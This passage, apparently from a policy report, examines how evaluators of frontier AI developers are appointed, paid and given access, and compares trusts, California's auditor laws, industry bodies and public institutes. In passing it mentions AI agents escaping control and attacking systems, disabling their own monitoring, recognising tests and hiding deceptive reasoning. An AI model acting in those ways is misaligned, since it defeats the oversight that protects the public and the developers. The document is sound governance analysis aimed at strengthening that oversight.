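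The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4 per cent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The employees who vote on protected matters would often have valuable shares too. Some founders and employees may care more about safety than money, but the trustees are the only group in the structure that holds no shares.

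Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors nominate new ones. Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee. This gives a manager a formal role in choosing directors, even though the trust is meant to keep managers in check. The trustees still have the final say on the seats they fill.

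Anthropic has also created a safety and risk committee of its board, which the White House Accord calls for. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan has experience from running a drug company, which must satisfy regulators before selling a product. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not publicly promised that this committee can halt a release when managers want to go ahead.

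### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

The best defence of these bodies is that they can act quickly on information outsiders don't have. Kolter can attend a meeting about a model before its release, ask to see the test results, and have his committee halt the release that week. No American regulator has that power, and Bonta's lawsuit came four months after the Hugging Face attack. If a catastrophe could happen within days of a bad decision, speed would matter more than almost anything else.

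But directors see only what managers show them unless they go looking. Toner's account of ChatGPT and Meta's description of cross-check are both warnings of this. Most directors and trustees are also part-time; Narasimhan, for example, has a large drug company to run. METR, by contrast, has six people working inside Anthropic. If METR reported its worst findings directly to the trustees as well as to managers, the trustees, who have the power to change the board, could act on more than what managers chose to tell them.

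The defence also depends on the insiders being willing to use their power. Boeing's directors could have demanded proper oversight of the 737 MAX, and Enron's could have dismissed Arthur Andersen. If nobody has visibly used a veto, managers may be behaving well because they expect a refusal, or the people holding the veto may always say yes. OpenAI's committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, but it hasn't published a record that would show which explanation is right.

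### Trustees who choose their own successors

The main objection is that these bodies answer to nobody outside the company. Anthropic's trustees hold its directors to account, but the public can't remove the trustees, question them or find out how they voted. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, only the company and sufficiently large groups of stockholders could go to court to enforce the trust's duties. If an escaped AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might be able to sue Anthropic for damages, but it couldn't take the trustees to court for neglecting their duties.

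Letting trustees pick their successors keeps the choice away from managers, who might look for someone agreeable, and from a government that might want to punish the company. Universities and charitable foundations often work this way, and many have kept to their purposes for generations. If the first trustees are careful and brave, they will probably look for the same qualities in their successors.

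But mistakes in the first selection can last just as long. If the first trustees know little about AI safety, they may not notice what is missing from a list of candidates. People also tend to choose colleagues they know and respect, and in a small field those colleagues may know the company's leaders too. Anthropic's right to be consulted makes this worse, because a trustee who wants a good relationship with the company will hesitate to appoint someone it dislikes. Making trustees financially independent does not prevent any of these problems.

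The objection applies somewhat less to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors also choose their own successors, but two elected officials negotiated limits on the directors' power and can go to court to enforce them. People in California and Delaware can vote those officials out. This gives those voters a little indirect influence over OpenAI's safety committee, but it excludes most Americans and the Australians whose health portal an OpenAI agent attacked.

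A company could keep control of appointments and still reduce the problem by publishing how often its safety body delayed or changed a release, whether members disagreed, and whether managers ever withheld information. It could also give members the right to publish a dissent when they resign, so that the public would know why they left. The Oversight Board already publishes its reasons and its disagreements with Meta, which is why outsiders know that Meta refused to suspend Hun Sen. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust publish far less about how they use their power, although they have far more of it over their companies.

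## Choosing an appointing body other than the company

Even if OpenAI's safety committee published every vote, its members would still have been appointed by people the company once picked. Other bodies could appoint the overseers instead. In late 2026, the candidates included state officials, an industry body, the US government, public institutes in Britain and the European Union, and panels of ordinary people. The appointing body has to decide who is qualified to review AI developers, who reviews which developer, and when to remove a reviewer. A government can also make only some of these decisions and leave the rest to the company, as California did in September.

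### Registered auditors whom the company still hires

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws set rules for auditors, but companies still choose their own.

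Bauer-Kahan's law creates a public registry. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a test of how well a model can hack may fall outside the definition. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these conditions, among others:

- The auditor can't have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable payment from the company doesn't count as such a tie.
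- It can't review a system that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign anyone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit can't look for a job at the company until they have finished.

An earlier draft would have made auditors wait a year after an audit before joining the company, but the final law has no waiting period.

The second law, by state senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier. California can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization if it shows expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the terms reported in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the organization can charge the company market rates, but its pay can't depend on what it finds. It must also tell the state and the legislature each year about changes in its funding and governance. The state can suspend it for conflicts of interest, misleading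 reports or poor cybersecurity.

Newsom then ordered officials to move faster. They must publish the criteria for designation by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

Neither law requires developers to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that a company might want an audit anyway, because a court can consider it if somebody sues over harm from a model. That also gives the company a reason to prefer an auditor who will report favourably.

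Screening auditors would still help if the state could tell good ones from bad. Suppose officials refused to license the two weakest of the five evaluators in the earlier example. A company that picked the most lenient of the other three would get one who catches 70 per cent of serious problems, the same as the average for a random draw from all five. But officials would need a reliable way to identify the two weakest. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well.

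California's check on registered auditors is also weaker than the regular inspections that US audit firms face. Its law lets officials investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct. The company being audited is unlikely to report an auditor for being too lenient, so complaints would most likely come from the auditor's own staff. The law forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report them.

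### A market in private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of licensing in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme has four parts:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those results.
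3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. The government watches the results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly.

A developer could still choose its regulator, but a regulator that attracted clients by being lenient would eventually lose its licence. Competition would then reward regulators for finding cheaper ways to reach the required level of safety. Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could also hire specialists and update their methods faster than a government agency.

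The scheme depends on the government being able to measure results. For common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, the government could compare thousands of conversations to see which regulator's clients did worse. Results are much harder to measure for rare harms, such as an escaped agent causing a disaster once in twenty years, because a lenient regulator could keep its licence through the nineteen years without one. The government would instead have to judge regulators by their methods, or by how often they caught deliberately planted flaws.

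McNerney's bill was originally close to this idea. In early drafts, the attorney general would have designated private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. A certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

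Dropping that protection was probably wise, because developers would presumably have shopped around for certificates as bond issuers did for ratings. But the final law also dropped the power to withdraw a certificate, so a designated organisation that concludes a model is dangerous can do little beyond telling the company.

Other states may set up their own versions. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. If each state licensed auditors by its own criteria and accepted the others' licences, auditors could get licensed in the state with the weakest criteria. The EU had this problem with device certifiers and responded by having foreign experts help vet them.

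### Letting state officials assign the auditor

California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on November 18, proposes going well beyond the September laws. Four outside experts, including Hadfield, advised on it. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters says the report also suggests the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire the auditors.

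Officials could draw a name at random from the licensed list, as the researchers did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, or choose whoever seemed best suited to the job. Either way, an auditor who annoyed a developer would have much less reason to fear losing future work. A lottery would also prevent the company or a politician from influencing the result, but it might send a team that specialises in biological weapons to investigate an agent that disables its own monitoring. Officials could avoid this by keeping a separate list for each speciality, but then each list would be short.

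Assigning auditors to developers could make the developers less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic went well partly because Anthropic wanted to know what METR thought. An assigned auditor would more often deal with staff who answer only the questions they have to.

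The report's proposed enforcement powers would partly make up for this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants a strong law, explains that developers would have to prove they were following the rules. If one couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development. Every large developer would also need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check the plan. Wiblin says the state could order an immediate shutdown if a danger was imminent and the company wasn't acting.

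These powers also make appointments more sensitive, because a company that received a shutdown order might argue that officials had chosen an auditor they expected to recommend one. That is a good reason to assign auditors by lottery, or at least to have different people assign auditors and order shutdowns.

A governor with the power to assign auditors could misuse it by choosing one who is too lenient or too harsh. California's budget depends heavily on the AI industry, which could tempt officials to choose a lenient auditor. CalMatters reports that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he used the report to attack President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies. A future governor might want a harsh auditor for a company whose founders support the other party. Spreading the decision among several people, as the Justice Department does for corporate monitors, would make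 either kind of misuse harder.

None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. He has also endorsed independent verification, but that could mean auditors whom officials assign or auditors whom companies hire.

By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but needing nearly all their votes would make the strictest rules harder to pass. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a law would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects companies that sue to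 rely on free speech, limits on California's power beyond its borders, and the right to due process before a shutdown.

### A body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

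FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbroking firms. The firms pay for it and elect some of its governors, but governors from outside the industry outnumber industry governors. FINRA employs its own examiners and decides which firms they visit, so a broker can't pick its examiner. It can fine or expel firms, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules.

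An AI body of this kind could pay enough to hire engineers who had built frontier models, and it could start work before Congress passes a law. Because the body would appoint the evaluators, no single developer could drop one for writing a harsh report.

FINRA, however, has more than 3,000 member firms, and an AI body might have six. If they split the costs equally, each developer would provide a sixth of the budget, and two of them could cripple the body by leaving. The members would also know one another well enough to see that examiners who were harsh on a rival could be harsh on them next. They could all be better off with lenient examiners.

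Hassabis's model therefore needs a law that makes membership compulsory and a public agency that can overrule the body, neither of which the developers can supply. Without the law, a developer that expected a bad result could leave the body. FINRA has both features and has still failed to catch serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that it had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite warnings about him.

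Elon Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. Rivalry and trade secrets would cause the same problems as in any peer review between developers, and OpenAI would be especially reluctant to give a Chinese company an unreleased model. A body with its own staff looks like the better version of the industry's idea.

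### The US government

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave federal officials no part in choosing evaluators. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main terms. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to do four things:

- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
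- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The structure resembles the one American law imposes on listed companies, except that no public board inspects the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to develop the standards themselves at regular meetings.

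Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is plain from the Accord's text. The Accord does say that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

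The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, support the bill, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has called for a committee vote. This requirement would be a large change, because a company could no longer respond to criticism by refusing to work with any evaluator. But if the company could replace one evaluator with another, evaluators would still face most of the pressure to be lenient.

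Anthropic's own legislative proposal from June has the same limitation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal as requiring developers to "regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer would still hire the evaluator.

A federal agency could assign evaluators to every American developer under one set of rules and give the evaluators security clearances to study weapons risks. The existing agency for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with the companies. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration reorganised it.

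Federal policy has been too unstable for federal appointment to be a safe choice on its own. Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office. After Trump changed course in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). An evaluator whose appointment depends on the president could lose it after an election, or after the president falls out with somebody. Anthropic, which had a dispute with this administration over cybersecurity in June, would have had good reason to worry if the same officials had been choosing its reviewers.

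Industry could also capture the process from the start. In May the administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to design a system for vetting models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that a group designed jointly with the companies under review could not be independent enough, and that a review without the power to block a release would achieve little. The point about blocking releases applies whoever appoints the reviewers. The objection to joint design may be too strict, because somebody has to explain to officials how the models work. A fixed term for the agency's head and published reasons for each assignment would give some protection against both capture and political revenge. However, the removals at the US audit board show that a president's appointees can quickly replace people who were supposed to serve fixed terms.

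### Public institutes in Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute already does much of what critics want from an independent evaluator. The government set it up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It is part of a ministry, taxpayers fund it, and it hires its own researchers, many of them from leading AI companies. A developer that lets the institute test a model doesn't pay it and can't pick a more agreeable institute in the UK.

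But the institute isn't a regulator, and developers can refuse to give it access. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the developers that had promised early access to their models had not yet provided it. Access later improved, and that autumn the institute joined its American counterpart in testing a new version of Claude before release. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in the hope of attracting investment and using their models in public services. Ministers who want that investment might not welcome a damning report from the institute.

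The European Union has more power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer hasn't provided enough information or there are signs of a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

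Some of those experts may come from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms, and they must be independent of the companies that develop AI models. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it thinks poses a serious risk, which can trigger an evaluation. So Europe has an appointing body outside the company, a list of qualified people, and a penalty for denying them access, while California would need new legislation to get all three.

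But Europe lets developers choose who does routine reviews. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code gives advertising for 20 working days as an example of a reasonable search.

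That second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it leaves the company to run the search and judge the applicants. The AI Office could fix this with little effort by keeping a list of available evaluators. A company would then have to approach everyone on the list before claiming that no suitable evaluator existed.

The EU's main weakness is political. European leaders want their own AI industry to catch up, and the US government has pressed them to loosen their rules for American technology companies. The Commission might therefore use its power to appoint experts only in a crisis, even though a routine examination a few months earlier would have done more good.

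### People chosen by lot, and seats for the public

None of these bodies gives the people at risk much direct influence over the choice of reviewers. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to study a question and make recommendations, could provide it. Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw members from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts with differing views and deliberate over several weekends.

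Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair met from 2016 to 2018. It recommended allowing abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. A lottery still depends on whoever runs it. Seven of the Irish members had to leave in early 2018 after the polling company discovered that one of its recruiters had found them through acquaintances.

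AI companies have also tried public deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, but they advised only on how a model should behave, and Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. An assembly with power over appointments might instead decide what counts as an unacceptable conflict of interest, or interview candidates to run the body that assigns evaluators. People without technical training can do this reasonably well, much as jurors can judge whether an expert witness is evasive. Assembly members shouldn't have to decide whether a model's monitoring is adequate.

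California already uses both expert screening and a lottery to choose the people who draw its electoral districts. Politicians used to draw the districts, which let them pick their own voters. Now state auditors screen applicants for skill and conflicts of interest and select the 60 best: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 others. Leaders of the legislature can strike out up to 24 of them. The state auditor draws eight names at random from the rest, and those eight choose six more. The state could use the same method to create a commission that assigns AI evaluators. Developers might also get a few strikes, which would let them remove someone biased against them without letting them choose the members.

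Reserved seats are a simpler option. The June draft of McNerney's bill would have created a seven-member commission. The governor would have appointed two members from AI businesses, an academic, and one representative each of civil society and workers. The attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board would have held the other two seats. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that trade associations opposed the bill.

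The commission isn't in the law that Newsom signed. A state agency will set the criteria for verification organisations with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This guarantees the industry a say in deciding who is fit to examine it. The agency can consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", but the law doesn't guarantee them a place.

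The value of even a guaranteed seat would depend on who filled it. A governor could choose a civil-society group that takes donations from an AI company, or one that wants to ban the technology. A single representative can also easily lose every vote, as the outsider on a hospital's ethics board can. Choosing people by lot avoids the governor's influence, but they would need training, pay and staff to challenge professionals.

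The table sets out who would choose the evaluator under each arrangement.

| Appointing body | Who decides which evaluator reviews a developer | Position in early December 2026 | Main strength | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed market | The developer, from people the state has approved | Law in California, with criteria due in 2027; audits voluntary | Keeps out the worst auditors | Developers pick the most lenient of the rest |
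| State assignment | State officials | A suggestion in California's November report | Ends the fear of losing the next contract | Political favouritism; too few auditors |
| Industry body | The body's staff | Under discussion between developers | Expertise and money | Members go easy on one another, or leave |
| US government | The developer under the Accord; an agency could take over under a new law | Accord in force but voluntary; FRONTIER Act not passed | One system for all American developers | Changes with each president |
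| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, using its own staff | Working, with voluntary access | Public money and technical skill | Developers can refuse access |
| EU AI Office | The Commission in an investigation; the developer for routine tests | Powers in force | Can fine a developer that refuses access | Rarely uses its powers |
| Commission drawn partly by lot | The commission | Used for electoral districts, not for AI | Hard for companies or politicians to control | Members depend on whoever briefs them |

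### When there are only a few evaluators to choose from

Any of these bodies would have very few evaluators to choose from. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, and Wiblin thinks there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Those who stay in universities often depend on companies for computing power.

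The people in this field also know each other. METR grew out of a research group founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later became one of Anthropic's first trustees. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded many AI safety nonprofits, including Redwood Research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

People who work on AI policy change employers quickly. Thirteen people wrote the Carnegie report on how to verify companies' claims. According to the notes in Ziosi, one has since joined Anthropic, two have joined Coefficient Giving, and one now works for the California emergency agency that helped to produce the state's November report. A fifth works at Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI has hired, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an official who tried to exclude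 everyone with a connection to a developer would have almost nobody left to choose from.

Suppose California wants to use a lottery to assign one of the five evaluators from the earlier example to a developer, and first removes any who have a conflict of interest.

| Evaluator | Serious problems it catches | Can it take the job? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | No, it has a contract with the developer |
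| B | 80% | No, its only qualified team leader left the developer six months ago |
| C | 70% | No, it is busy with another developer |
| D | 60% | Yes |
| E | 50% | Yes |

The state tosses a coin between D and E, which catch 55 per cent of problems on average. If 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, the evaluators will miss 90. Readers will see 890 clean reports, so the chance of a serious problem after a clean report is about 10 per cent. It was 7 per cent when all five evaluators were in the draw, and 11 per cent when the company picked the most lenient. The lottery is still fair, but the shortage of evaluators removes most of its benefit.

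In this example, the best evaluators are excluded first because developers have already hired them, which seems realistic. If the state let A back into the draw despite its contract, and A still caught 90 per cent of problems, the chance of a problem after a clean report would fall to about 8 per cent. But the contract might have made A more lenient. Excluding A improves the reviews only if its ties to the developer have reduced its detection rate to below 55 per cent, the average for D and E. A strict conflict rule can therefore do harm if ties distort evaluators' judgement only slightly. Nobody has measured how much they distort the judgement of AI evaluators.

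Sending both D and E would help more. If they missed problems independently, both would miss only one problem in five, and the chance of a problem after a clean report would drop below 5 per cent. But the state would then have nobody left to check their work or replace them the following year.

Officials could treat some ties more strictly than others. Current contracts, shares and a promised job should rule an evaluator out, because they give it something to lose. For a job that ended years ago or a shared donor, officials could usually require disclosure and add a second reviewer with different ties for balance. California's 12-month rule on former employees roughly follows this approach. A large accounting firm can comply by assigning a different member of staff, but a nonprofit with one qualified team may have to turn down the job.

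In the longer run, the appointing body needs more evaluators to choose from. It could pay for training, give universities the computing power they now get from companies, and promise new evaluators enough work to survive their first few years. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. A state that assigns evaluations can offer steadier work than a developer that may lose interest after the next release. A bigger pool also makes opinion shopping easier, so the state should start assigning evaluators before it pays to expand the pool, or at the same time.

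### Choosing on behalf of people elsewhere

An official in Sacramento who assigned an evaluator to OpenAI would answer to Californians, not to anyone in Texas, Kenya or Australia. California is a practical choice because the leading developers have their offices and most of their staff there, but that doesn't give the state a right to accept risks for everyone else.

This matters less when an appointing body is making developers safer than when it is deciding how much danger is acceptable. An Australian has little reason to object if California sends OpenAI a stricter examiner, but has a serious objection if a Californian panel accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling hospitals abroad in exchange for a better model. Appointing evaluators in one state is therefore easier to defend if their reports go to other governments, which can then judge the risk to their own people.

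Other governments could also help choose the overseers. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluation, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that a coalition of mid-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic weight to persuade developers to follow common safety guidelines. A developer could afford to leave any one of these small markets, but not thirty at once. O'Shaughnessy was more cautious in the same article, saying that an international system will be very hard to create until the United States has a national one.

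A lottery could in principle cover the whole world. In 2021 organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change picked 100 places at random, weighted by population, and recruited one person from each. The group roughly resembled the world's population, with far more members from India and China than from Europe's capitals. But no government had authorised it, and none had to act on its conclusions. A world assembly on AI would have the same problem, though it could still publish a view on which risks people outside the United States would refuse to accept.

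California could take a more modest step now. McNerney's law lets the state agency consult international standards bodies and any other relevant stakeholders as it writes its criteria, so the agency could invite foreign governments and their AI institutes to nominate evaluators for California's list and to object to names already on it. Australia could then nominate someone it trusted to examine how OpenAI contains its agents, though it would have no say in what California did with the findings.

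## Setting pay, access, publication and dismissal

Suppose Australia nominated an examiner for OpenAI and California approved the choice. OpenAI could still decide which employees the examiner met, delete the most important page of the report, and end the visit after six weeks. The examiner would then discover and publish little that OpenAI wanted to keep quiet, even though OpenAI had no part in the appointment.

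Good terms can also partly make up for letting a company pick its own evaluator. If the company can't cut the evaluator's pay, limit what it sees, edit its findings or dismiss it, an honest evaluator has little to fear from writing a harsh report. The company could still have picked a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator would still not be accountable to the people at risk. But a company can improve its terms quickly, without waiting for the law that a new appointing body may need.

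METR has separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from autumn 2026, which makes it easier than usual to judge the effect of an agreement's terms. Because the evaluator is the same, the large differences in what it can see and publish come from the companies and the contracts.

### Who pays the evaluator, and with what

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the most obvious doubts about money. Stanciuc reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no other customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. Accenture's evaluators will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards. Anthropic says it is paying for this work directly only because no pooled or government fund exists yet.

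Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a hard case under that rule. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Losing that would hurt the managers who run the account far more than the firm. Accenture's own programmers also rely on Claude, so a damning report on it would be awkward for the firm, although the firm would also have good reason to want to know about the faults.

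NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But developers do give METR free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens for testing a developer's own model are hardly a favour, because testing the model requires running it, but free tokens for other work are closer to pay, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR could remove most of the doubt about its independence by paying the normal price for everything except the evaluation itself.

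Transluce, another nonprofit research lab, has an agreement with OpenAI that comes close to this. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Such help is hard to avoid when the models can't leave OpenAI's systems.

The prospect of a later payout can influence an evaluator as much as its fee. Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's evaluators, sells tools for studying the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is good evidence that its founders want something else. Even so, an evaluator's owners shouldn't have to think about a takeover while they write up their findings, and a contract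 could rule one out until a year after the work ends.

A company that believes pooled funding would be better doesn't have to wait for a government to set it up. Anthropic could put several years of fees into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, and let the trustees decide which evaluators receive them. Other developers could pay into the same trust. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, far more than a team of six evaluators should cost. The companies would have to stay out of the trustees' decisions, or evaluators would have several clients to please instead of one.

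### What evaluators can see

Evaluators used to have very little access to the models they tested. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage about the tests that METR's parent organisation ran before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. According to the passage, a reliable judgement would require evaluators to test the final version of the model and to fine-tune it themselves, training it further to bring out abilities it might not otherwise show.

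Later, testing the final version became common, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that works against the company could do serious damage in that time. Many risks also depend on things that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The Hugging Face break-in is the best argument for putting evaluators inside the company, because it happened during development and a check shortly before release could not have prevented it.

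Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

1. Evaluators investigate one narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is working on these terms, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
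3. Evaluators have access close to an employee's, with similar rights to publish. So far only METR has this.

The six METR researchers can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

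Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. The first two exclusions shouldn't matter much for most safety questions, but the third could matter more. Evaluators often look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a new architecture could move some of that reasoning into a form nobody can read. METR would probably notice if the written reasoning became less detailed, but it might struggle to find out why.

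OpenAI's evaluators can also see some valuable material. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. But each evaluator gets only what OpenAI thinks its task requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR had asked for a broader survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring, because they haven't settled its scope.

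Apollo's review is broader and will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that tough testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are worth examining. However, Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and almost anything an AI company does could fall under IP protection.

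### Choosing whom evaluators talk to

OpenAI also approves which employees its evaluators can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages.

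Suppose 50 people have worked on the system that contains OpenAI's agents, and five of them know about a serious flaw. If evaluators pick ten of the 50 at random, they have a 69 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If managers pick the ten, the chance could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, depending on whom they choose. Even managers with nothing to hide might send the most senior people, when the flaw is known mainly to junior engineers who work with the system every day.

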